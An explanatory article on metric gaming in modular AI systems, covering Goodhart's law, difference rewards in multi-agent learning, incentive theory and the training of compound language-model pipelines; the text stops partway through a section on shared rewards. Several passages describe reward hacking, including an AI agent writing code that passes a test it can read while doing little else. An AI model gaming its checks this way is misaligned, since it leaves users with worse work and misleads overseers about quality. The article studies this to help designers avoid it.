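# Metric gaming in modular AI systems judged by combined scores

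## Modules, component targets and combined scores

Metric gaming means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are open to it in two places because they consist of several parts. Engineers train or tune each part against its own target, then judge the assembled system by one number that combines several measurements. Either kind of score can rise while the system does its job no better, or worse. Documented cases come from fields including self-driving cars, medical question answering and teams of AI agents.

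### Two modular systems

A module, or component, is a part of a system with its own inputs and outputs that engineers can train, tune or test separately. The usual example is the software of a self-driving car, known as the driving stack. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical order in which its modules run. A perception module uses data from cameras, radar and laser sensors to work out what objects are around the car, where they are and how fast they are moving. A prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. The planning module then chooses a safe and comfortable path, and the control module turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

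A language-model pipeline has a similar structure. Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers staff questions from its internal documents. One model rewrites the question as a search query, a retriever fetches twenty documents, a ranking model keeps the best three, and a large language model writes an answer from those. Voice assistants have even more parts. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a study of how such parts interfere with one another, mentions models that transcribe speech, infer preferences and rank options.

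Teams build systems this way mostly for practical reasons. Modules make debugging easier, and a team can replace one without changing the rest. A cloud provider may own one of the models, so downstream users can't change it. A personalization model may need an update every few hours, and Wu and colleagues point out that retraining a large language model that often is unrealistic. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) adds that separate modules let engineers work in parallel, but that different traffic scenarios often require different interactions between modules, which makes it harder to keep them independent.

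The alternative is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole path from sensor data to driving commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing it, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, has moved from many specialized models to fewer, larger ones, but holds that a pure end-to-end system does not meet its safety bar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design in which distinct components train jointly and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. Guan, Liu and colleagues observe in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), that many systems called end-to-end keep structured intermediate steps. Many also keep a separate training target for each step, so replacing the old pipeline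 does not eliminate the problem of component targets.

### Component objective, aggregate score, underlying function

The component objective is the score or reward that engineers train or tune one module to raise. For a perception module, this is often average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds the objects present while avoiding false detections. The aggregate score is one number computed from several measurements and used to judge a whole system. The underlying function is what the system is for, such as bringing passengers to their destination without hurting anyone or giving an employee the correct answer.

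Component objectives are proxies, and they can miss what matters most to the next module. In *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) give the example of a prediction module trained to assign high probability to the paths road users actually take. This training may concentrate on people who are easy to predict at the expense of jaywalkers. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes a similar problem in perception, where a detector built to maximize average precision treats all object types and locations alike, whether or not they affect where the car should go.

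### An invented example: the emergency monitor

The following example and its numbers are invented. A monitoring service watches for emergencies and sends alarms to a human operator. Its detector module raises alarms, and its filter module then discards those it classifies as false. Over some period, 100 real emergencies and 10,000 harmless events occur.

The detector team works to raise recall, the share of real emergencies that the detector catches. The filter team works to raise the share of false alarms that the filter removes. Management judges the monitor by the mean of those two scores.

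| | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies the detector catches | 90 | 98 |
| False alarms the detector raises | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of false alarms the filter removes | 90% | 99% |
| Share of real alarms the filter passes | 95% | 70% |
| Mean of the two component scores | 0.90 | 0.985 |
| Emergencies that reach the operator | 85.5 | 68.6 |
| False alarms that reach the operator | 10 | 10 |

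The retuned detector is more sensitive. It catches eight more emergencies but raises ten times as many false alarms, which its score does not include. To keep the operator's load at ten false alarms, the filter's team has to make the filter far stricter. The filter then also discards more real alarms, which its score does not include either. The mean score rises to 0.985, while the number of emergencies that nobody hears about more than doubles, from 14.5 to 31.4.

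Each team's choice was reasonable by its own score. If the filter had kept its old setting, 93.1 emergencies would have reached the operator, more than before, along with 100 false alarms. The damage comes from the way the modules interact, which neither component score measures. The number of emergencies that reach the operator does measure it, and this field would call that number a held-out measure if nobody ever trains, tunes or selects on it. Theorists have also worked out formal conditions under which a gain for one module is always a gain for the system, and the two rewards here clearly fail to meet them.

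Wu and colleagues produced the same effect with real models. Their system estimated distances from a pair of camera images, then fed the estimates to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. When they trained the distance model with a different loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), its test error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the car detector on the better estimates, but its average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100. They think the likely reason is that the new loss improved accuracy at short range but reduced it somewhat at long range, where most of the cars were.

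The pedestrian detector also got worse, but for a different reason. One version's bird's-eye-view score fell from 50.49 to 48.29. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the distance estimates had improved, but training had included people farther away, whose outlines had become noisier. When the researchers trained only on nearby pedestrians, the improved distance model raised the score from 51.84 to 53.99. So a better module can hurt because it has improved in the wrong place, or because the next module cannot use the improvement. Wu and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which two modules make errors that cancel out, so correcting one leaves the other with nothing to offset it.

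### Goodhart's law

The general principle is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. According to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography, it was first mentioned in a paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom that Goodhart wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He originally wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives the background. Several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had moved steadily with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target.

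The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit that sentence to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It covers any measure and any target, whereas Goodhart wrote only about a policymaker trying to use a statistical relationship.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that share the name, and the monitor can illustrate each.

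- Regressional: a score is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also picks a lucky error. If the team tries twenty detectors on the same 100 emergencies and keeps the winner, that detector will on average do less well on the next 100.
- Extremal: the link between score and goal held in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Higher recall meant more emergencies reaching the operator until the push to 98 swamped the filter.
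- Causal: someone acts on the score in a way that does not pass through the goal. Well-staffed shifts acknowledge alarms quickly and also save more people, so the team makes the software acknowledge every alarm at once, and nobody arrives any sooner.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the score. A contractor who earns a fee for each confirmed emergency splits one fire into ten alarms.

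The regressional kind is the mildest and the only unavoidable one, since every inexact measure has some error. How much harm it does depends on how the error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and examine the options with the very highest M. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal fades among these options, but extremely slowly. If huge discrepancies are more common than under a normal distribution, as with a power law, the correlation can turn negative. Their rule of thumb for such cases is that when the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, choosing more strictly than the top 49% can backfire.

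Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and plenty of optimization goes well. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They built small artificial worlds, such as grids to walk across, gave each a true reward, and trained programs on a distorted copy of that reward with increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This figure depends on how they sampled the worlds and distortions, so it can't be used as an estimate for deployed systems.

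### Ways of combining measurements

An aggregate score needs a rule for putting its parts together, and the rule fixes what a system can trade away. Three are common.

The simplest combined score is the weighted sum, S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …, where each m is a measurement and each w its weight. It allows compensation, meaning that gains on one part can make up for a failure on another. The weights determine how large those gains must be. If safety has a weight of 0.5 and comfort 0.25, a loss of 0.1 on safety lowers S by 0.05, and a gain of 0.2 on comfort raises it by the same amount.

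Training losses are often sums of losses for separate tasks. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) works with SparseDrive, a driving model whose original loss is the plain sum of five terms, for detection, mapping, motion forecasting, planning and depth. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) uses a weighted sum over similar tasks. It keeps the weights from an earlier system so that the comparison is fair, but this also carries over trade-offs chosen for that system. With either loss, training can make planning slightly worse in return for better maps, as long as the total loss falls.

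A second rule multiplies the weighted sum by certain sub-scores, called gates, so that failing one removes all or much of the credit: S = g₁ × g₂ × (weighted sum of everything else). If any collision sets a gate to zero, a comfortable ride cannot make up for a crash. Two kinds of trade are still possible. First, a gate usually checks a threshold, so a car that misses a cyclist by ten centimeters passes just as a car that leaves two meters does, and a system can give up that margin to raise other sub-scores. Second, when failing a gate only shrinks the score, gains elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. If a violation multiplies the score by 0.6, a system that commits it and thereby raises the rest from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.54 instead of 0.5.

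The third rule gives credit for a group of requirements only when the system meets every one of them. Success on one requirement therefore cannot compensate for failure on another in the same group, though compensation can still occur between groups if the final score adds them up. Meeting four requirements out of five earns as much as meeting none, so when the fifth is out of reach, the system loses no credit by failing the other four.

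None of these rules would have detected the problem with the retuned emergency monitor if they still used only the two component scores. The product of the scores rises from 0.81 to 0.97 with retuning, and an all-or-nothing rule with a threshold of 0.9 for each module gives both versions full marks. A gate that requires at least 80 emergencies to reach the operator does fail the retuned monitor, because it adds a measurement of the underlying function, but it would still pass the old monitor if that number fell from 85.5 to 80. Thomas and Uminsky would prefer that people not combine several measurements into a single score at all.

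### Who does the gaming

People can game metrics knowingly. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of English hospitals in the 2000s, which faced strict targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals canceled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or moved stretchers into hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were.

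The definition does not require intent, however. A developer who tries twenty versions and ships the one with the best score has gamed the metric to the extent that the score was due to luck, and may never find out. Wu and colleagues changed a loss function and got a distance model that really was better by its own test. A training algorithm keeps whatever changes raise the score, whether or not they serve the intended purpose. An AI agent that can read the test for its work may write something that passes the test and does little else, and whether it "meant" to is a separate question from whether the work is good.

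Metric gaming inside a learning system is usually called reward hacking. Thomas and Uminsky define it as an algorithm optimizing its reward in a clever way that subverts the designer's intent. In their example, a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo learned to pass forever if the rules allowed passing. Karwowski and colleagues treat Goodhart's law as a special case of reward hacking, in which optimizing the reward helps at first and does harm only beyond some point. They also cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that no non-trivial proxy for a true reward is guaranteed to be safe from hacking. Metric gaming is the broader term because it also covers cases outside the learning system, such as the developer who picks the winner and the hospital with stretchers in its hallway.

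## The bar problem and rewards for single components

In the emergency monitor, each team raised its own score and the system got worse. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, working at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s, asked how a designer could choose the separate scores to prevent this. They considered systems of many agents, each a program that learns by trial and error to raise a private reward. A function G, which they call the world utility, measures how well the whole system does. The designer starts with G and has to find private rewards that produce a high G when every agent pursues its own. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) gives communication satellites, network routers and chemical plants as examples, but the description fits a module with a component objective equally well.

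### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if an agent that changes only its own behavior raises its private reward exactly when it raises G. Let gᵢ be agent i's private reward. For any two states z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does, gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′). Another name for the property is local-global alignment.

The monitor's filter fails this test if G is the number of emergencies that reach the operator, because the stricter setting raised the filter's own score but lowered G when the retuned detector was held fixed.

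A weaker condition requires only that any change which benefits every agent also raises G. Private rewards that add up to G always meet this condition, but Wolpert and Tumer show that it guarantees very little. Their example is rush-hour traffic without any controls. Total travel time would fall if every driver arrived sooner, but each driver controls only one car, and drivers who all look after their own trip can jam the road.

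The other property is learnability, which measures how much an agent's reward depends on its own action. Wolpert and Tumer define it as how much the reward changes when the agent acts differently, divided by how much it changes when everyone else does, and describe this as signal over noise. When the ratio is low, the agent's reward varies mostly because of what other agents do, so it can hardly tell which of its own choices were good.

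The easiest way to get a factored system is to give every agent G itself as its reward, which Wolpert and Tumer call a team game. Learnability is then poor in any large system, because many other agents also affect G. A reward that depends only on the agent's own action has perfect learnability, but it usually cannot be factored. Suppose one agent sets a number x, another sets y, and G = x·y. A perfectly learnable reward for the first agent can depend only on x. But raising x increases G when y is positive and decreases it when y is negative, so any such reward favors the wrong change in x for one sign of y.

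The two properties conflict because the components interact. If G were a sum of separate contributions, each component could be rewarded for its own contribution, and both properties would be fully satisfied. But when the right action for one component depends on what the others do, its reward has to depend on them too.

Wolpert and Tumer's compromise is the difference reward, which is the value of the system with the agent minus its value without the agent:

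Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

They named it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never lived. The second term does not depend on what the agent does, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of the agent's options unchanged, and the system stays factored. The subtraction also cancels most of what the other agents contribute, which improves learnability.

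### Forty agents and two nights

The standard test case began with W. Brian Arthur, who in 1994 described people deciding each week whether to go to a bar called El Farol that is only pleasant when it isn't crowded. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, changed the choice to one among several nights. In their basic version, a night with y visitors is worth

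V(y) = y·exp(−y/c)

and G for the week is the sum over the nights. The value of a night rises until c visitors have come and then falls, as the bar goes from dead to packed.

A smaller case, with 40 agents, two nights and c = 6, can be worked out by hand. The best split puts 6 agents on one night and 34 on the other, sacrificing the second night to keep the first uncrowded. The quiet night contributes 6·exp(−1) = 2.21 and the packed one 0.12, for a total of 2.32.

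If each agent's reward is instead an equal share of its night's value, the rewards add up exactly to G. An agent on the crowded night gets 0.003 but would get a seventh of V(7), or 0.311, on the quiet night, so it moves. G falls slightly, and the next agent on the crowded night faces nearly the same choice. Agents keep moving until the split is 20/20, where each gets 0.036 and would get only 0.030 by moving. G is then 1.43, almost 40% less than at the start.

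Here are the two options open to an agent in the crowd at the 6/34 split, under three possible rewards:

| Reward | If the agent stays | If the agent moves | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | 0.003 | 0.311 | Move |
| Team reward (G itself) | 2.325 | 2.315 | Stay |
| Difference reward | −0.017 | −0.027 | Stay |

Under the difference reward, an agent on the crowded night gets a negative reward whether it stays or moves, because one more visitor makes either night worse. It stays because it does less damage in the crowd, where there is little enjoyment left to lose. The gap between staying and moving is 0.010 under both the team reward and the difference reward, which is exactly the change in G. An agent on the quiet night has a difference reward of 0.034 and would get −0.015 in the crowd, so it stays too, and the good split holds.

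These two rewards differ in how much noise surrounds that 0.010. Suppose three of the six agents on the quiet night switch to the crowded night for a week. G drops from 2.32 to 1.90. An agent that attended the crowded night throughout sees its team reward fall by 0.43 because of the others' switch, about forty times the effect of its own decision. Its difference reward changes by less than 0.006. The equal share gives the clearest signal of the three at this split, but in the wrong direction.

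### The original experiments

Wolpert and colleagues used 168 agents, seven nights and c = 6. Each agent estimated the reward for each night and updated its estimates after each visit. It chose nights at random, favoring those with higher estimates, and its choices became less random over time. The agents used the same learning settings under all three rewards, and the performance curves are averages over 50 runs.

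| Reward | Factored? | Learnability | Average weekly value in a typical run, week 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | No | Clear signal, wrong direction | 3.25 |
| Team reward | Yes | Poor | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | Nearly | Good | 13.05 |

With the difference reward, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 went on the seventh, which is the best possible arrangement. With the equal share, agents spread evenly over the week, and performance got worse as they learned. Agents with the team reward also reached the optimum, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as agents with the difference reward. In a version where only one night of the week had any value, agents with the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as those with the difference reward.

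Wolpert and colleagues put the learnability of the difference reward at about 11 times that of the team reward. The formula in Wolpert and Tumer's longer paper gives about 23 for these settings, but either figure fits the slow convergence. The difference reward also requires less information, because an agent can compute it from the attendance on its own night, whereas the team reward requires the attendance on all seven nights.

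The difference reward also had an advantage in bin packing, where the task is to fit items into as few bins as possible. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari gave each of 20 items an agent that chose its bin. After 200 steps, agents with the difference reward used 3.32 bins on average, while those with the team reward used 7.84. Simulated annealing, a standard search method without learning agents, used 6.00. The team reward did worse than this even though it was perfectly aligned with the overall goal, because the agents could not learn effectively from it.

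The problem is harder in larger systems. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert had up to 1,000 agents decide which faulty measuring devices to combine so that their errors canceled. A refined difference reward, which subtracts the expected value of G over all the agent's possible actions, beat a simple greedy search by a factor of up to twenty. The plain difference reward did not benefit from the extra devices in the same way.

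All of these are toy problems, and the bar is especially easy because agents affect one another only through crowding. The table says "nearly" for the bar because an agent's choice this week slightly changes what others do later, and the reward leaves that out. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, which applies the theory to network routing, argues that such omissions are justified when the indirect effects are small enough to count as noise, because the gain in learnability then outweighs the loss in factoredness.

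When the indirect effects are large, the method can fail badly. Wolpert and Tumer built an example in which some agents are leaders, and each leader has two followers who must attend whatever night the leader picks. Suppose night 1 is worth 1 to the system when all three attend, and night 0 is worth nothing. To compute the difference reward, the designer resets the leader's choice to night 0. A designer who doesn't know about the followers leaves them on night 1. This combination can never occur, but G still assigns it a value. If that value is 1.5, the leader gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the good night and 0 for the bad one, so it learns to pick the bad one.

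When the values were chosen to be as harmful as possible, performance started low and got worse. At week 500, Wolpert and Tumer began adding to each agent's presumed sphere of influence the two agents whose attendance was most closely correlated with its own, and the system soon reached the optimum. The emergency monitor is similar, because retuning the detector led the filter's team to change the filter. A reward for the detector that treated the filter as fixed would not have reflected most of the damage.

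### Teams and measured work in economics

Economists had reached related results about people. In Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), nobody can observe how much effort each team member puts in, only the team's joint output. The central theorem is that no rule that divides the whole output among the members makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no member gains by changing only their own effort.

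Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof. In outline, suppose one of n members slacks off slightly and output falls a little. Since nobody knows who slacked off, everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each of them. At the efficient point, the effort a member saves is worth about as much as the output lost, so total pay would have to fall by about n times the loss. But a rule that shares out exactly the output can cut total pay only by the loss itself. Each member therefore bears too little of the cost of slacking, which is the free-rider problem.

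The solution is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the output. For example, everyone could receive a fixed sum if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise. Holmström concluded that an outside principal has a role in running such schemes, which do not balance the budget.

The equal share in the bar problem is a balanced budget of this kind, although effort is no burden to the agents there and the failure comes from crowding. The difference reward is unbalanced, since at the 6/34 split the forty rewards add up to −0.38 while the system is worth 2.32. With human workers, somebody would have to collect that money, but for software the rewards are only numbers in a training program. The difference reward is closely related to the Groves mechanism in economics, which pays each participant its marginal contribution to the total.

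*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) is about measurement itself. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to focus on the basic skills on the test. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, only some of which can be measured, and paying more attention to one makes it harder to attend to the others.

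One of Holmström and Milgrom's results concerns a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure, but whose work is worthless without courtesy and attention to detail, which can't be measured. They consider contracts that pay a base wage plus a rate for measured performance, and prove that the best one sets the rate to zero, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's attention away from the unmeasured part. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, but it relies on people being willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and to do it the way the client prefers. A training algorithm doesn't supply this unrewarded effort, so removing the reward is rarely an option for a software module.

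Their other proposal applies better to modular systems. If one worker's tasks are all easy to measure and another's are all hard to measure, the employer can give the first strong incentives without distorting the second's work. Similarly, the designer of a modular system would put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate modules, and train intensively only the modules whose scores cover their whole job.

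In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) judged that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". He cited Wells Fargo, where managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. He had seen a similar problem in his first job, when he collected data from a Finnish company's factories for a planning model that would guide investment. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers to feed into the model so that their plant would get its share.

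### The assumption that G is right

Wolpert and Tumer define world utility, G, as the function "we are ultimately interested in optimizing", and the rest of the theory depends on that definition. In AI terms, G is the underlying function itself, but a real project uses an aggregate score in its place. Factoredness with respect to that score guarantees only that each module's gains raise the score. If the score has a loophole, good alignment and high learnability will help the modules find it faster.

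Even the bar problem shows how much depends on the choice of G. At the 6/34 split, which scores well on G, 34 of the 40 agents have a night worth 0.003 each. At the 20/20 split, which scores poorly, everyone has a night worth 0.036, about ten times as much. Anyone who cares how most visitors fare would prefer the even split, and would conclude that the equal share works and the difference reward fails. The mathematics cannot settle which split is better, because it starts by assuming that G is the sum over nights.

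The guarantee also covers only one agent changing at a time. Under the difference reward, every agent at the 20/20 split does better by moving, but if all forty move at once, the split is 20/20 again. They can escape this pattern only if there is some randomness in their choices. A factored system can also settle on an arrangement that no single agent can improve, even though a coordinated change by several agents might.

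The designer must also be able to calculate what G would have been without the agent. For a bar, this takes one line of arithmetic. A car cannot drive without its perception module, but the theory allows any fixed substitute, such as last year's version. To compute the reward, the designer must then estimate how the whole car would have performed with the old module, for every change tested during training. Developers of language-model pipelines often train another model to estimate each component's contribution instead, which adds another score that can be wrong.

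## Language-model pipelines trained part by part

Each agent in the bar problem chose from seven nights, but a component of a language-model pipeline can write any text, which affects the final score only through the models and tools that come after it. Researchers call such pipelines compound AI systems. Developers train a single neural network by tracing the error in its output back through every layer to work out how to adjust each weight. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, explains that this doesn't work for compound systems because their components are not differentiable. Components pass each other text, such as a sentence or a search query, and text doesn't vary smoothly, so the error can't be traced back through it. Developers often tune each component against its own score instead.

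The assistant that answers staff questions from internal documents is an example of retrieval-augmented generation. Developers usually train the retriever in such a system to find documents similar in meaning to the question. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) points out that this goal differs from finding documents that help the model answer correctly.

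### A better retriever and worse answers

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, built an assistant for questions about AI policy, using a collection of 947 laws, standards and guidelines. They tuned the retriever on relevant and irrelevant passages, and the answering model, a small version of Mistral, on human choices between pairs of answers. One of their retrieval scores was mean reciprocal rank. If the first relevant passage is third in the list, the retriever gets 1/3 for that question, and the score is the average over all questions. Tuning raised it from 0.64 to between 0.73 and 0.75, depending on the training examples. The answers got no better:

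| Retriever | Answering model | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.581 |
| Original | Original | 0.605 |
| Tuned | Original | 0.580 |
| Original | Tuned | 0.601 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 0.559 |

With both parts tuned, the assistant was less accurate than the original model without documents. Yet tuning had also raised the answering model's own score, the share of its claims that the retrieved text supports, from 0.78 to 0.80. The accuracy test had only 300 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. The safer conclusion is that a large gain in the retrieval score did not improve accuracy.

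Some questions concerned policies missing from the collection. For these, the retriever often returned related but outdated documents, and the model gave confident wrong answers based on them. In other cases, the retriever returned a passage from the wrong country, because governments borrow each other's wording. Mean reciprocal rank also depends only on the first relevant passage. The share of relevant passages that appeared in the top twenty results fell from 0.59 to about 0.50.

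In a more controlled test on 2,724 questions, *Less is More for RAG* (2026) kept the answering model fixed and varied only the choice and order of passages. A standard relevance score did not reliably predict answer quality, especially when the model received five passages instead of one. Conversely, in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a retriever tuned on whether the final answers were right became worse on some datasets at finding documents that contain the answer.

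### Optimas: learning a local reward from the global one

Optimas, a method from Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, keeps a separate score for each component but learns that score from the performance of the whole pipeline. Each component gets a local reward function r, a model that reads the component's input x and output y and returns a number. The function is aligned with the global score R if, for any two possible outputs y and y′,

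r(x, y) ≥ r(x, y′) implies E[R | y] ≥ E[R | y′]

where E is the average over repeated runs of the components downstream. This is close to factoredness, but Wolpert and Tumer derived their rewards from a known formula for G, whereas Optimas has to estimate its rewards from examples.

One of the test pipelines answers questions that require facts from several documents. It has a question rewriter, an information extractor, a retriever, a hint generator and an answer generator. Optimas trains the rewriter's local reward as follows:

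1. Run the pipeline on a question as far as the rewriter.
2. Have the rewriter produce two different versions of the question.
3. Run the rest of the pipeline from each version, repeatedly if its output varies, and average the final scores.
4. Label the version with the higher average y⁺ and the other y⁻.
5. Train the reward function to give y⁺ the higher number.

The last step uses a ranking loss:

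L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The loss is 0.69 if the function scores both versions equally, 0.13 if it scores the better version higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores the worse version higher by 2. The loss accounts for which version was better, but not by how much.

Optimas then picks a component at random and tries to raise its local reward. It improves a prompt by generating several candidates and keeping the one with the highest average reward. It trains model weights with reinforcement learning, and it tries different values for settings such as the number of documents to retrieve. This saves time because most candidates are tested without running the whole pipeline. Before adopting a change, Optimas runs the whole pipeline on 20 validation examples and rejects the change unless the global score rises.

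The local rewards need refitting after each accepted change, for two reasons. First, components upstream of the change now send their outputs to a component that behaves differently, so an output that used to help may do harm. In the emergency monitor, for example, a detector reward fitted before the filter changed would have kept scoring the more sensitive setting higher. Second, components downstream of the change receive inputs unlike those their reward functions were trained on. Optimas refits each reward function on a small batch of new comparisons and some old ones.

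Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the process ends in a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. As in the bar problem, changing several components together might still improve it.

The Optimas paper tested its method on five pipelines. The "best alternative" below is the strongest result from any other optimization method it tested. The other methods included DSPy and TextGrad, which rewrite prompts; LLMSelector, which chooses a model for each component; and REINFORCE, which trains weights directly on the global score.

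| Pipeline and global score | Unoptimized | Behavior cloning | Best alternative | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product recommendation, accuracy | 21.21 | 21.55 | 21.89 | 24.24 |
| PubMedQA medical questions, accuracy | 57.46 | 58.80 | 67.93 | 69.13 |
| STaRK-Prime biomedical search, reciprocal rank | 40.73 | 36.95 | 41.40 | 50.54 |
| HotpotQA multi-document questions, F1 | 33.80 | 21.16 | 44.90 | 50.48 |
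| BigCodeBench programming, pass rate | 36.67 | 27.78 | 35.71 | 38.92 |

Behavior cloning has its own column because it is another plausible component score that did harm. It rewards a component for producing text similar to what it produced in successful runs. On HotpotQA, this cut the score by more than a third, to slightly below the 21.58 that a single model achieved without a pipeline. Similarity is a poor guide here because a rewritten question with one wrong name is very similar to the right question but may be useless.

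Wu, Sarthi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but two of the five comparisons use a weaker one. The Amazon gain is measured against the unoptimized pipeline, although REINFORCE did better, and the BigCodeBench gain is measured against TextGrad, which did worse than no optimization. Using the best baseline in all five comparisons lowers the average to 10.6%. Most of the test sets are also small. The Amazon test has 99 cases, so the gain over the unoptimized pipeline is three more correct recommendations. The gains on HotpotQA and STaRK-Prime are much larger, but those tests also have only about 100 questions each.

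The learned rewards were only roughly aligned. Given two outputs, they scored the one with the better global result higher 78% of the time on average, and 65% of the time on PubMedQA. They did far better than GPT-4o, which was right 49.5% of the time, about chance, when asked to judge the outputs from 20 examples. But a reward that ranks about a fifth of all pairs wrongly will sometimes give harmful changes a higher score, so the check on the whole pipeline probably matters a good deal.

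### Preferences about the whole system

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, argue that people's preferences about a system's output do not simply break down into preferences about its parts. Their example is a request for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier. GPT-4 wrote three captions and the image generator DALL-E drew a picture from each. In one attempt, the captions progressed from a calm cat to a slightly irritated cat to a very angry cat, and each picture matched its caption, but the pictures did not show a clear progression. In another attempt, the captions described a slightly annoyed, an angry and a furious cat, and the pictures did show a clear progression. Grading the captions or pictures one at a time would not reveal the fault in the first attempt, because whether the second picture is right depends on the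 first and third.

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that one fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group only if the agents never interact, so that each adds the same amount no matter who else is present. Optimas is consistent with this result because its local rewards are valid only for the current state of the other components.

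The method that Wang and colleagues propose, SysDPO, extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs by making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For the cat pictures, the probability of a complete run is a product:

p(run) = p(captions | request) × p(picture 1 | caption 1) × p(picture 2 | caption 2) × p(picture 3 | caption 3)

DPO uses the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term for each model call. A single preference between two complete runs can therefore train both models without tracing errors through the captions.

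Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B as the caption writer and Stable Diffusion as the image generator. An automatic scorer rated each picture from 0 to 1 on a requested attribute, such as brightness. The researchers ranked sequences by a formula that rewards a large, evenly spaced increase in these scores, and used the rankings as preference data for training.

| Training | Sequences in the right order |
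|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| None, but picking the best of four attempts | 67% |
| Image generator only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| Both together | 73% |

Most of the gain came from the language model, and joint training beat picking the best of four attempts by only six points.

A second experiment directly compared joint training with training part by part. One small language model drafted an answer and another revised it. GPT-4 Turbo then judged whether the revised answer beat the preferred answer in an existing dataset. The pair won 12.8% of the time without training, 16.6% after each model was trained separately, and 19.8% after joint training. The order of these results supports Wang and colleagues, but joint training's advantage over separate training is only about six answers out of 193 test questions.

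### Lazy agents under a shared reward

A simpler design gives every agent the final score as its reward, like the team game in the bar problem. ReMA, a training method for mathematical reasoning, does this with two agents. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors progress, a reasoning agent carries out the steps, and the two take turns until they reach an answer. Both run on the same model with different instructions, and every turn gets credit or blame depending on whether the final answer is right.

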